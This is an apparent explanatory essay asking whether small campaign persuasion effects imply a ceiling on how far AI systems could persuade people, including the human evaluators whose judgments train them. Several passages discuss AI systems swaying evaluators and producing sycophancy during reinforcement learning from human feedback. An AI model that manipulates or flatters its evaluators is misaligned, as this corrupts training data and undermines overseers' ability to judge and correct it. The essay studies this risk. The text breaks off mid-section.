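# Minimal persuasion effects in politics as evidence of ceilings on AI persuasiveness

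## How persuasion is measured and how human judgments train AI systems

Political scientists use the term "minimal effects" for the finding that campaign messages change few votes and few settled opinions. The idea goes back to surveys of American voters in the 1940s. It dominated communication research for decades, according to *Persuasion* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2009), a review of the evidence on advertising, campaigns and fund-raising. Field experiments have since added support, including 49 in one pooled analysis of American campaigns.

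AI systems can hold long, well-informed conversations about politics, and many people worry that they could change minds on a large scale. One recent reply is that if professional campaigns barely move voters, there must be a limit to how far people can be persuaded, and AI will face it too. This reply matters beyond elections because companies train AI systems partly on the judgments of evaluators, who compare and rate the systems' answers. If nobody can be persuaded past a certain point, there is also a limit to how far an AI system could sway its evaluators.

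### What a message can change

A message can change a factual belief (whether crime rose last year), an attitude (whether courts should hand down longer sentences) or a behavior, such as voting or donating. Changing one often doesn't change the others. A reader may learn that crime fell and still want longer sentences. A voter may come to like a candidate more but not vote, while a reminder card may get a loyal supporter to vote without changing any of their opinions.

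Researchers who study campaigns and researchers who study AI persuasion have mostly measured different outcomes. DellaVigna and Gentzkow concentrate on behavior such as purchases, votes, donations and share trades, and leave out research that relies mainly on self-reported attitudes. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured attitudes. In their experiments on conversations with AI systems, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with political statements on a scale from 0 to 100. A person who moves from 30 to 40 on this scale has moved a fair distance but still disagrees. Comparing a ten-point change in ratings with a near-zero change in votes therefore means comparing different outcomes as well as different persuaders.

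Evaluators' work involves more than one of these categories. When they judge that an answer is correct, they form a factual belief. When they feel that one of two answers is more helpful, their response is closer to an attitude, and clicking to record their choice is an act.

### Experiments and effect sizes

In a randomized experiment, researchers randomly assign people to receive the message (the treatment group) or not (the control group). This makes the groups similar on average in every other respect, so researchers can attribute a later difference between them to the message if it is larger than chance would likely produce.

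Researchers usually measure persuasion in percentage points (pp), the difference between two percentages. If 44.8 percent of one group votes and 47.2 percent of another does, the difference is 2.4 pp. Experiments on attitudes use the same unit for the difference between average ratings on a 0 to 100 scale. An average rise of 10 pp on that scale can mean that everyone's rating rose by 10 points, or that one person in five rose by 50 and the rest did not change.

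When studies use different scales, researchers make effects comparable by dividing each one by the standard deviation (SD), the typical spread of answers. A 5-point effect on a 0 to 100 scale with an SD of 25 and a 0.3-point effect on a seven-point scale with an SD of 1.5 both equal 0.2 SD. After this conversion, the same shift in points looks larger on a question where people's answers lie close together.

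Some messages also never reach people, because nobody is home when the canvasser calls or a letter goes unopened. The intent-to-treat effect is the average effect of being assigned a message, whether or not the person received it. The effect on the people reached is larger. Researchers can estimate it by dividing the intent-to-treat effect by the share reached, provided that assignment has no effect on people who don't receive the message.

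DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe an online advertising experiment on more than 1.5 million Yahoo users in which the result depended on whether the analysis covered the whole treatment group or only the people who saw the ads. Only 64 percent of the treatment group saw them. The group as a whole bought 3 percent more than the control group, a difference that chance could explain. When the experimenters looked at the people who had seen the ads, they found a significant positive effect. This analysis needs further assumptions, because chance did not decide who in the treatment group visited the pages where the ads appeared. The intent-to-treat effect, which covers the whole group, is the natural figure for a campaign manager with a budget, but the effect on those reached is more relevant to whether there are limits on how far people can be persuaded.

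### The persuasion rate

Even the effect on those reached leaves something out, because a message cannot convince people who would have done the thing anyway. In the published version of their review, DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010), in *Persuasion*, therefore compare studies by the persuasion rate, the share of people not already convinced whom a message convinces, among those it reached:

f = (yT − yC) / ((eT − eC)(1 − y0))

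Here y is the share of a group that acts as urged, e is the share exposed to the message, and T and C stand for treatment and control. The term y0 is the share who would act without any message; if it hasn't been observed, the control group's share approximates it. The formula assumes that a share y0 of each group acts regardless of the message. Of the remaining 1 − y0, a fraction e receives the message, and a fraction f of those is persuaded to act, so y = y0 + e·f·(1 − y0). Subtracting the control group's equation from the treatment group's and solving for f gives the expression above.

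In a 1998 door-to-door drive to raise turnout in New Haven, turnout was 47.2 percent among voters assigned to a visit and 44.8 percent among the others, an intent-to-treat effect of 2.4 percentage points. Canvassers reached 27.9 percent of the voters assigned to a visit, so dividing by 0.279 gives an effect of about 8.6 points for those reached. Dividing again by 0.552, the share who would not have voted without a visit, gives 15.6 percent. The table also includes the cards that the same experimenters mailed and a hypothetical mailer that DellaVigna and Gentzkow use as an illustration.

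| | New Haven, visits | New Haven, mailed cards | Invented mailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turnout, treatment group | 47.2% | 42.8% | 81% |
| Turnout, control group | 44.8% | 42.2% | 80% |
| Share reached | 27.9% | 100% (assumed) | 10% |
| Intent-to-treat effect | 2.4 pp | 0.6 pp | 1 pp |
| Effect on those reached | 8.6 pp | 0.6 pp | 10 pp |
| Persuasion rate | 15.6% | 1.0% | 50% |

The invented mailer raises turnout by only one percentage point, but it persuades half of the readers who would not otherwise have voted. The 1.0 percent figure for the real cards is a lower bound because nobody knows how many people looked at them.

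The persuasion rate also has weaknesses. It needs a yes-or-no outcome, so it does not apply directly to ratings on a 0 to 100 scale. It measures net change, so people the message pushed the other way cancel out people it persuaded. It also depends heavily on the estimate of how many people were exposed, which is often a guess. For example, in *Blameocracy* (2025), a study of blame in political rhetoric on Twitter, the persuasion rate for donations is 0.94 percent on the broadest assumption about how many users the rhetoric could have reached, and about 9.45 percent if it reached a tenth as many.

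A deeper problem is that the common formula combines the effect on the people reached with 1 − y0, which describes the whole group. People who open the door to a canvasser may vote at a different rate from their neighbours. Jun and Lee (2018), in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, show that the formula does not in general estimate the persuasion rate of any population, and they add in the peer-reviewed version that it often overstates the true rate. DellaVigna and Gentzkow expect the persuasion rate to vary with the quality of the message, the sender's incentives and the audience's prior beliefs.

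### From preference comparisons to a trained AI system

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, first learns to continue text. Turning it into an assistant takes further training, and one long-standing method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. In reinforcement learning, the system tries something, receives a numerical score, and shifts toward whatever scores higher. Nobody can write down a rule for scoring how helpful an answer is, but people can look at two answers and say which is better. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives this as a main reason the method works.

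Researchers first used human judgments to train AI systems on tasks that did not involve language. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), the tasks were Atari games and simulated robots. People watched pairs of short clips of a system's behavior and picked the clip they preferred, and their choices replaced a score supplied by the environment. The people choosing did not need to understand the algorithm.

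The standard recipe for language models comes from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, who built OpenAI's InstructGPT. They hired 40 contractors on the strength of a screening test and went through these stages:

1. The contractors wrote model answers to prompts, and the researchers trained the language model to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
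2. For some 33,000 prompts, the contractors looked at several answers from the system and ranked them. Each pair within a ranking is a preference comparison, the choice of the better of two answers.
3. The researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. It reads a prompt and an answer and puts out one number, and training adjusts it until the answers people preferred get the higher numbers. (The mathematics comes in a later section.)
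4. The language model then answered another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A penalty kept the system from drifting too far from where it began.

Developers can repeat the training cycle with new comparisons of the improved system's answers. The effect of this training was large enough that contractors preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times its size.

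In the last stage, the reward model replaces the human evaluators and applies what it learned from them, including their mistakes, to answers they never saw. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the result reflects the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the method can amplify evaluators' biases and can produce sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear.

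A preference comparison also records little information. Lambert points out that the preferred answer need not be correct, only better than the alternative. Some companies have let evaluators rate how strongly they prefer one answer, on scales of up to eight points, but then reduced the rating to a choice between the two answers before training the reward model. The training data then doesn't distinguish slight preferences from strong ones.

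Developers now combine human comparisons with AI judges, written checklists that an AI judge applies to each answer, and automatic checks in fields like mathematics, where a program can verify the result. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI judgments in the latest systems is unknown outside the companies, and that AI judges have not fully replaced people. Anthropic reported in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 that paid workers still help through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing" (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but low in bias, meaning that people disagree but their errors do not all lean the same way. This would no longer be true if persuasive answers pushed many evaluators in the same direction.

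### The inference from voters to evaluators

The argument that minimal effects in politics make evaluators safe from persuasive AI has five steps.

1. **Settled views barely move.** Campaigns and advertising leave nearly all votes and settled opinions where they were. A settled view is one that rests on much prior information or on loyalty to a group, and that a person repeats when asked again.
2. **The cause is a limit in people.** The messages fail because of how people hold their views, and better messages or better delivery would not change much.
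3. **AI meets the same limit.** A more skilled persuader gets closer to it and does not pass it.
4. **Evaluators share it.** People who compare and check AI answers resist persuasion in the way that voters do.
5. **Effects below the limit do little harm.** If an AI system can shift each judgment only slightly, the system that comes out of training is only slightly worse.

Each step in the argument could fail even if the earlier ones hold. Field experiments on campaigns provide direct evidence about whether settled views move, but much weaker evidence about why they do not. The claim about evaluators applies findings about voters choosing between familiar parties to paid workers choosing between two answers to a question they may never have considered. The claim about harm goes further, from one person's opinion to a model that has learned from tens of thousands of choices.

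Hackenburg and colleagues note that influential theories of communication imply "hard psychological limits to human persuadability", and that such limits, if they exist, may restrict further gains in AI persuasiveness. They do not say how high any limit would be.

### Meanings of "ceiling"

For this argument, a ceiling is a level that persuasive effects do not exceed, however skilled the persuader. Good evidence for a ceiling would come from studies that made the persuader steadily more skilled, held the audience and its exposure fixed, and found that the effect leveled off while participants could still have moved further on the response scale.

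A low average effect in the field is much weaker evidence of a psychological limit on persuasion, because it can arise without one. Few people may have received the message, the message may have been poor, the other side's campaign may have offset it, or the effects may have differed widely between people and averaged out to little. Jun and Lee re-examined earlier studies and found that persuasive effects do vary a great deal between people and settings.

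The end of a rating scale can make it look as if persuasion has reached a limit. Someone who starts at 95 out of 100 can rise by at most five points, whatever the argument. Hackenburg and colleagues guarded against this in their first set of issues by choosing ones with moderate initial support. Scores for AI systems can also reach the top of their scale. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, an experiment with 25,982 participants, the leading models already had perfect scores for "task completion", meaning that they wrote coherently and stayed on topic. Those scores could go no higher, but that doesn't tell us how much further a reader could be persuaded.

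An earlier version of that work, *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (2024), uses "ceiling" in yet another sense. It describes an "imminent ceiling" on how much more persuasive developers can make single written messages by making models larger. When Hackenburg and colleagues later compared formats directly, GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive in conversation than through a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 52 percent more persuasive. The plateau for single messages was therefore not the limit of how far an AI system could shift people's views.

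## Evidence for a ceiling from campaigns and advertising

The sociologists Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and their colleagues ran the 1940s voter surveys that led to the minimal effects view. Their books *The People's Choice* (1948) and *Voting* (1954) described campaigns that mostly strengthened voters' existing loyalties. Joseph Klapper drew a similar conclusion about the mass media as a whole in *The Effects of Mass Communication* (1960).

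Critics reasonably replied that both sides in an election advertise, so the effects of their messages could cancel out. A survey of the whole electorate would then show little change, however persuasive the messages were. By the 2010s, nearly every review of research on campaigns had rejected the minimal effects view. Kalla and Broockman revived it in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), using field experiments that avoid this objection. Their best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections is zero.

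### Forty-nine field experiments

Kalla and Broockman gathered every study they could find, published or not, that used a randomized experiment or a similarly credible design to measure how mail, phone calls, visits or ads from American campaigns affected people's choice of candidate. Across the 40 field experiments they found, the average effect was close to zero when campaigns contacted voters within two months of a general election. Their best guess is that contact persuades about one voter in 800 (0.13 percentage points). The most optimistic estimate they think the studies allow is one in 175 (0.57 percentage points).

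Only two of the studies close to a general election had statistically significant effects, about as many as chance and a mild bias toward publishing positive results would produce. Misreporting in surveys does not explain the result, because the average effect was −0.02 percentage points in experiments that randomized whole precincts and did not rely on survey answers.

This literature had little evidence on conversation, which one would expect to persuade best. Only eight studies had tested visits or phone calls within two months of a general election, and their average effect of −2 percentage points had a standard error of 1.7, too large to conclude much. So Kalla and Broockman ran nine new studies in 2015 and 2016 with Working America, a national door-to-door canvassing organization.

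In the new experiments, voters first took an online survey with dozens of questions on political, social and cultural topics. Canvassers later knocked on their doors and, once they reached the right person, gave either the political message or a placebo. Everyone in the comparison had opened the door, so the researchers did not need to estimate what share of people the message had reached. They then asked voters about the candidates in follow-up surveys.

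The canvassers asked which issue mattered most to the voter's family and how the voter would vote that day, said their organization was independent of any party, and then went through the candidates' records on the issue the voter had named. The pooled effect of these visits, measured within two months of the 2016 election, was −0.005 SD with a standard error of 0.020, or about a quarter of a percentage point in the wrong direction. When Kalla and Broockman added their late studies to the earlier ones, the average effect of personal contact was 0.58 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.50 to 1.66. For mail, ads and other impersonal contact, it was 0.28 percentage points, with an interval from −0.27 to 0.83.

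Poor canvassing is an unlikely explanation because the same organization did well elsewhere. Its visits raised support for a candidate in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral primary by about 11 percentage points, nearly three times the average in other studies of primaries. In North Carolina in 2016, its visits raised turnout by nearly 2 points, 43 percent more than expected from earlier research on canvassing.

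### Party labels and time to the election

Kalla and Broockman attribute the pattern to the information voters already have. In a general election, candidates have party labels, and few Americans now hold views that would pull them away from their party. By the last weeks, voters have also met nearly all the information and arguments they care to retain, mostly through the news. A campaign then has little to add, and drawing attention to a point that everyone is already discussing has little effect. A campaign can persuade more when there is no party label or the vote is far off. The table gives Kalla and Broockman's predictions about whether contact and advertising will persuade.

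| Type of election | Close to the election | Long before the election |
|---|---|---|
| General election (party label) | No | Yes, but the effect will decay before the election |
| Primary (no party label) | Yes | Yes, but the effect may decay |
| Ballot measure (no party label) | Yes | Yes, but the effect may decay |

The predictions cover only contact and advertising. A candidate who changes position, or who gets better press coverage, might still win votes.

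The left-hand column fits the evidence well. Contact had clear positive effects in primaries and ballot measures, and most of those contests were competitive, so competition alone does not prevent persuasion. In one of the new studies, canvassers in North Carolina left flyers about a nonpartisan race for the state supreme court, and support for the endorsed candidate rose by 0.18 standard deviations, or about 9 percentage points. The canvassers' spoken appeals about the presidential and Senate races during the same visits had no detectable effect. The right-hand column remains untested for primaries and ballot measures, because every experiment on them took place close to the vote.

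For general elections, four studies measured how early effects held up over time. The table shows the effects in percentage points.

| Campaign | Early contact, measured early | Early contact, measured late | Late contact, measured late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailers, state legislative races | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
| Television ads, Texas governor | 5.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Visits, Ohio Senate race | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
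| Visits, Washington state legislative race | 5.8 | 1.9 | not measured |

Only the effects in the first column are statistically significant. The television ads, for Rick Perry's campaign, lost their effect within a week.

These early effects complicate the case for a ceiling. Ordinary campaign messages moved general-election voters by 3 to 6 percentage points, but the voters later returned to their earlier views. This is evidence against lasting change, and it suggests that politics gives people time and reasons to change back. An evaluator who compares two AI answers records a choice within minutes, so a later change of mind would not affect the training data.

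Kalla and Broockman also found three cases of statistically significant persuasion within two months of a general election. In Oregon in 2008, an abortion-rights group surveyed voters and sent mail only to those who shared its position, many of whom did not know that their Republican senator did not consistently share it. The mail corrected their beliefs and raised support for the senator's opponent by 3.9 pp. In North Carolina in 2016, a flyer attacked the governor for a law on which bathrooms transgender people could use. It appeared to win over Black voters but alienate white voters, so the canvassers removed many white voters from their lists. In Ohio, the organization used an early experiment to identify voters who seemed persuadable, and later visits to them raised support for its presidential candidate by an estimated 2.75 pp.

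All three results could be flukes, as Kalla and Broockman warn, and the Ohio estimate requires stronger assumptions than a randomized experiment would. They think the cases are rare because the campaigns had to spend heavily on surveys or trial runs to find out whom to approach, and because the opponents had taken unusual or unpopular positions. But the expense is a practical limit, and it would matter less to a persuader that could cheaply find out what each person believed.

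### Rival campaigns, saturation and unread messages

Experiments that randomize individuals answer the old objection that campaigns only seem ineffective because rival ones cancel out. Suppose each party's ads would win it 5 percentage points. If both parties advertise, the overall vote stays the same and a survey shows no effect. But if researchers withhold one party's ads from a randomly chosen control group, the rival party doesn't know who is in that group, so its ads reach the control and treatment groups equally. Support for the first party should then be 5 points lower in the control group. Kalla and Broockman's analysis found no such gap on average in experiments close to general elections.

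The design does not remove one effect of competition, which is that hearing the other side may weaken every message. This would happen in both groups. Kalla and Broockman's theory assumes something like this, since they expect attempts to draw attention to one consideration to fail when voters are hearing competing arguments. Their near-zero average therefore describes persuasion when the other side is also arguing, whereas an AI system explaining its answer to an evaluator may have no opponent.

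Another objection is saturation. The hundredth leaflet may do nothing even if the first 99 did a lot, and an experiment that adds one more leaflet would miss their effect. Kalla and Broockman reply that contact does persuade in hard-fought primaries and ballot measures. They also found that the vast majority of voters in the competitive elections they studied had received no other persuasive visit, but these voters could still have been saturated with arguments from television and the news. Kalla and Broockman accept that most of the experiments measured a single contact, and that many effects too small to detect could add up over a campaign.

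In the canvassing studies, a campaign worker spoke to each voter face to face. Some theories hold that people are hard to persuade because political messages never reach them, but that cannot be the reason in these studies.

### Advertising in the 2016 and 2020 elections

An average near zero can also hide large effects in different directions for different people or ads. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) tested for this in 59 experiments covering 49 campaign ads and 34,000 people. In each of 29 weeks between March and November 2016, the researchers recruited a representative sample of Americans and showed them either prominent new ads from the presidential campaign or a car insurance ad as a placebo. Participants then rated the candidate and said how they planned to vote.

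On average, an ad moved ratings of the candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale in the direction its makers wanted. It moved vote intention by 0.7 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants did notice the ads. *Errata on Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)*, which corrects eight figures without changing any conclusions, reports that between 91 and 96 percent of those who had seen a campaign ad remembered it.

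The effects also varied little. Attack ads worked about as well as positive ones, and ads from candidates about as well as ads from outside groups. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded similarly, as did people inside and outside battleground states. Coppock and colleagues estimate that the true effects on vote intention have an SD of about 2 pp across experiments. An ad two SDs better than average would then move vote intention by almost 5 pp right after viewing. That would be enough to matter in a close race if it lasted, but it is still modest for a professional campaign's best work.

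These results also show how earlier research could have made the effects of ads look larger than they were. If journals had published only the statistically significant results from this series, readers would have seen four large effects on candidate ratings, three of them in the wrong direction. Theorists could then have tried to explain why those ads had worked or backfired, even though most of the variation was sampling noise.

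In these experiments, general-election ads moved candidate ratings slightly more than primary ads did, although the difference could be due to chance. If party labels block persuasion, as Kalla and Broockman argue, primary ads should have had the larger effect. Effects on vote intention did seem to shrink as the election approached, as Kalla and Broockman would expect. Both projects found small effects in presidential campaigns, but the reason is still somewhat uncertain.

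Both mostly measured small doses. The pollster Mark Mellman mocked such experiments by comparing them to a diet study: "One group ate a single potato chip, the other had none." *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) tested a much larger dose. In 2020 the left-leaning nonprofit Acronym spent $8.9 million over eight months on online ads against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden in five battleground states, and withheld all of the ads from a randomly chosen control group. The analysis covered almost two million voters whom Acronym considered persuadable, and those whom the advertising platforms could identify saw an average of 754 ads each.

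The program changed turnout by −0.06 pp, with a confidence interval from −0.30 to 0.17. Turnout rose by 0.4 pp among people who leaned toward Biden and fell by 0.3 pp among those who leaned toward Trump. This 0.7 pp gap is very small for eight months of advertising, but it is more informative than the overall change, because a partisan campaign can succeed by encouraging one side and discouraging the other without changing total turnout.

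This experiment has a serious gap as evidence for a ceiling on persuasion. Public records show who voted but not for whom, so Aggarwal and colleagues could not measure whether the ads changed anyone's choice of candidate. The treatment group also received less advertising than the figure of 754 ads suggests, because Facebook matched only 60 percent of the group to accounts and about half of the videos played for at least two seconds. Dividing the turnout estimate by the share reached barely changes the conclusion, since the confidence interval then extends to about half a percentage point. Averages may also hide effects on narrower groups. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (2026) criticizes research on digital campaigns for neglecting differences between groups and, as its title indicates, reports an effect on turnout from ads aimed at particular voters.

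Other experiments partly fill this gap by measuring votes or opinions. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) randomized digital ads by precinct, with more than 1.1 million impressions, and found only a small effect on the Democratic vote share. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025), a review of this literature, describes an experiment that removed political ads from Facebook and Instagram users' feeds for the six weeks before the 2020 election. The researchers found no effect on opinions of the candidates, political knowledge, polarization or turnout.

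Commercial advertising is not much more powerful. Simon and Altay cite a pooled analysis of 751 short-term estimates in which a 1 percent increase in advertising spending raised sales by an average of 0.12 percent, with a median of 0.05 percent. The effect also declined over time. People usually care less about which brand they buy than about which party governs them, so party loyalty cannot fully explain why mass advertising has so little effect.

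### The range of persuaders tested

These experiments tested messages that human campaigns chose to send. Their results put a bound on what campaigns achieve in practice, but not on what any possible persuader could achieve. None of the experiments raised the persuader's skill step by step, as a test for a ceiling would.

The low variation among the 49 presidential ads comes closest to such a test, because some ads should have stood out if skill made a large difference. But professionals made all of them, in the same short format, for the same race, and mostly about the same two candidates. Comparing persuaders of similar skill reveals little about what a large increase in skill would do. Larger samples of the same kind of message, including the archive of real campaign ads that Hewitt and colleagues (2024) analyzed, do not solve this problem.

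A defender of the ceiling can answer that campaigns have had strong incentives to find more persuasive methods. Spending in the 2024 American election cycle exceeded $15 billion, according to Simon and Altay, and consultants who could reliably move even 2 percent of voters would be worth a fortune. If a better method were easy to find, people whose careers depend on winning should have found it after decades of well-funded effort.

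The history of turnout research weakens this answer. Kalla and Broockman recount that some ways of contacting voters seemed to have only small effects on turnout until researchers redesigned the messages around psychological theories, such as the theory that people respond to social pressure. The new messages had sizable effects and campaigns quickly adopted them, which suggests that a large and motivated industry had been overlooking better messages. Kalla and Broockman think the same could happen with persuasion. They point to theory-driven work that has changed attitudes quickly, including their own earlier experiment in which doorstep conversations durably reduced prejudice against transgender people.

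The canvassing results are stronger evidence for a ceiling than the advertising results, because they show that conversation and some tailoring are not enough by themselves. Working America's canvassers asked each voter what mattered most to them and built their case on the answer, but close to the election they still failed to persuade voters. However, they had a script and only a few minutes at the door, and no canvasser can know the details of every issue a voter might raise.

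### The argument that people are not gullible

Extending these results to persuaders that nobody has tested requires a reason why people would resist them too. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier offers one in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). He argues that people are good at deciding whom to trust and what to believe, and that nearly all attempts at mass persuasion by politicians, preachers and advertisers therefore fail.

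In *Hugo Mercier on why gullibility and misinformation are overrated*, an interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Mercier argues from evolution that communication lasts only if both sides benefit on average. If listeners were regularly misled and harmed, they would evolve to stop listening, much as animals in dark caves lose their sight. Humans depend on what others tell them far more than any other ape does, so he reasons that they must have ways of sorting useful messages from harmful ones.

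Mercier calls these abilities "open vigilance". People check whether a claim fits what they already know, whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning, and whether the arguments hold up. On this account, human ancestors were probably more like chimpanzees, which usually ignore a person who points to something for them, than like gullible creatures who slowly learned to doubt. Humans could safely become more open because they could check what they were told. When the checks give no reason to accept a message, people keep their earlier beliefs. Mercier writes in the book, as quoted in a review on the website *Traditions of Conflict*, that "by default we veer on the side of being resistant to new ideas."

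This would explain the campaign results, since a stranger at the door with an obvious motive, or an unsolicited 30-second ad, gives voters little reason for trust and little argument.

It does not imply a ceiling, however. In the same interview, Mercier says that strong enough arguments produce "the most dramatic changes of mind". The evidence comes from short logical and mathematical puzzles that most people confidently get wrong. They readily give up their answer when shown a clear demonstration of the right one. If open vigilance works as Mercier describes, then people resist weak arguments from sources they have no reason to trust, and a persuader with better arguments or a better reputation should move them further. A system that argues well, knows a great deal and has been right many times would meet these conditions better than any campaign.

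How dangerous this is depends on how well people can tell good arguments from ones that only look good. The *Traditions of Conflict* reviewer agrees that people resist new ideas but thinks Mercier underestimates how well self-interested manipulation can work. Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, hypothesizes that the optimization that makes chatbots useful may also give them characteristics that bypass people's vigilance, even when nobody intends to deceive. This is compatible with the evolutionary argument, which requires only that our ancestors benefited on average from listening to the speakers they met. People could still misjudge a new kind of speaker that sounds fluent and expert on every subject without effort.

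Mercier also distinguishes intuitive beliefs, which guide what people do, from reflective beliefs, which people may profess without acting on them. Someone can join a flat-earth group for the company and still live as if the Earth were round. Odd beliefs are less worrying for society because people never act on many of them, but evaluators' shallow impressions count as much in AI training as their firm beliefs.

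### Applying the argument to AI

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, applied this reasoning to AI that generates text and images. They considered the fears that it would produce more misinformation, make misinformation more convincing, and tailor it to each reader. They argued that demand limits the effect of greater quantity, since false stories are already plentiful and free, yet a small group of very active users accounts for most of the consumption. They also argued that most people would rarely see the more convincing fakes because they get their news from a handful of mainstream outlets. AI can also make reliable news more appealing, and since reliable news is far more common, the boost to misinformation would have to be 20 to 100 times larger to outweigh the boost to reliable news.

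On tailoring, they cited evidence that targeted political messages have small effects that depend on context, and they expected political advertising in general to stay weak "because persuasion is difficult". They noted that most of their evidence comes from wealthy democracies with competitive media. A more important restriction is in a footnote, where they excluded the possibility that chatbots could form relationships with people and then mislead them, calling it entirely speculative at the time. The 2023 argument therefore applies to messages that AI helps to write and has little bearing on long conversations with an AI system.

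By 2025, Simon and Altay accepted that conversations with AI systems can change opinions on a wide range of topics, but they argued that AI would still have little influence on elections. They said that AI systems are not necessarily more persuasive than the best existing messages, and that getting people to talk to a chatbot costs more than showing them an ad. They also cited a survey in which only 7 percent of people used generative AI for political news and 27 percent trusted it for that purpose. Later experiments cast doubt on their claim about the best existing messages.

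Some of the evidence is about judgment in general and so bears more directly on evaluators. Experiments on social learning show that people give their own beliefs more weight than what others tell them, even when they have no reason to think they are better informed. In a pooled analysis of more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, people were good at telling true news from false, and they erred more by doubting true stories than by believing false ones. An AI system trying to mislead an evaluator would have to overcome this stubbornness. However, the false stories in such studies were not written by a system trained to win the reader's approval.

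After a large British study of AI persuasion, Simon returned to the subject in an opinion piece, *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*. The piece accepts that AI systems can persuade by making dense, compelling arguments, but maintains that deeply held political beliefs remain hard to shift. Much of the argument now depends on conditions outside the persuader's control. Messages must compete for scarce attention, people avoid sources they dislike, and participants in the experiments, unlike voters, were paid to talk to the AI.

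Those conditions may well protect elections, but they protect the training of AI systems much less, because companies pay evaluators to read closely and judge whatever the system writes. In this respect, evaluators are more like the paid participants than like voters who can ignore a leaflet.

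## Evidence that people update quickly on unfamiliar and factual questions

Kalla and Broockman attribute the small effects of late campaign contact to what voters already know, but their field experiments could not rule out that voters reject information that conflicts with their party loyalty. If prior knowledge is the reason, the same voters could change their views substantially on a question they have heard and thought little about. The small effects would then reflect the conditions of presidential elections more than a general limit on how much people can be persuaded.

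### Loyalty and prior knowledge as rival explanations

Kalla described the two explanations in Grossmann's podcast *When Information About Candidates Persuades Voters* (2022). Under the loyalty explanation, which Kalla and Broockman call "partisan intoxication", partisans resist unwelcome facts about their own side, have little motive to judge candidates accurately, and grow more partisan as the election approaches. Under the informational explanation, voters weigh each new fact against everything they already know.

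Both views fit the earlier field results, in which contact with voters worked better early in a campaign and in contests without party labels, but they differ on other points.

| | Partisan loyalty | Prior information |
|---|---|---|
| Effects for well-known and less-known candidates | Small for both | Larger for the less-known one |
| Voters who move | Independents and the candidate's own party | Members of the other party too |
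| Specific and vague messages | No clear reason for a difference | Specific messages work better |
| Why effects shrink near the election | Loyalty grows stronger | Voters have learned more |

The informational view suggests another reason why early campaign effects fade. The control group may have later learned the same things as the voters who received early mailers, which would close the gap between the groups even if none of those voters changed their minds back. This could explain effects that faded over months, but it is unlikely to explain why the effect of the Texas television ads disappeared within a week. Forgetting probably also plays a part.

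### The arithmetic of new evidence

Political scientists often describe the informational view as Bayesian updating. A person starts with a prior belief, considers how likely the new evidence would be if the belief were true and if it were false, and shifts toward whichever possibility makes the evidence more likely. Coppock (2019), in a draft of *Persuasion in Parallel*, sets out the version researchers have debated most, in which a person starts with a best guess and some uncertainty around it. The person's new view is an average of that guess and the evidence, with more weight on whichever is more precise.

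Suppose that a view rests on n independent items of evidence, all equally good, and the person then meets one more item of the same quality. The average becomes:

new view = (n × old view + new item) / (n + 1)

The new item therefore gets a weight of 1/(n + 1), which is 0.5 percent when n is 200 and 33 percent when n is 2. The table applies this formula to two people who both start at 30 on a 0 to 100 scale and see evidence pointing to 90.

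| Items behind the old view | Weight of one new item | View after one item | Weight of 25 new items | View after 25 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 50 | 93% | 85.6 |
| 200 | 0.5% | 30.3 | 11% | 36.7 |

The two people follow the same rule and trust the evidence equally, but one piece of evidence moves the first by 20 points and the second by 0.3. An experimenter who tested only the second person could easily conclude that people are almost impossible to persuade.

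This arithmetic sets no ceiling on persuasion. If a persuader supplies k items, their combined weight is k/(n + k), which approaches 100 percent as k grows. However, the items must be new and independent, and the listener must believe them. A campaign that repeats one slogan 25 times has supplied one item. On a familiar subject, a persuader may also run out of things the listener hasn't heard, and this practical constraint could look much like a psychological limit on persuasion.

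People do not follow Bayes' rule exactly. In classic experiments that Coppock describes, participants watched colored balls being drawn from one of two urns and estimated which urn it was. They consistently changed their estimates by less than the rule required. The rule also allows people to interpret evidence in strange ways. Someone who thinks NASA faked the moon landing can treat film of a rocket launch as further proof, reasoning that a good hoax would include it. Showing that people are "Bayesian" is therefore less useful than testing the specific prediction that they change their views more when they know less.

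### The better-known and the less-known candidate

The 2020 presidential election offered such a test because voters knew much more about Donald Trump than about Joe Biden. In *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small?*, Broockman and Kalla (2023) ran four survey experiments with 113,742 people and 291 messages. They randomly assigned participants to see a message for or against one of the candidates, or no message, and asked how they would vote.

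Messages about Biden, whether positive or negative, moved the margin between the candidates by about 4 points, compared with about 1.5 points for messages about Trump. (The margin moves by 4 points if two voters in a hundred switch sides.) Party loyalty alone does not explain this difference, since both men were their parties' nominees in the same race.

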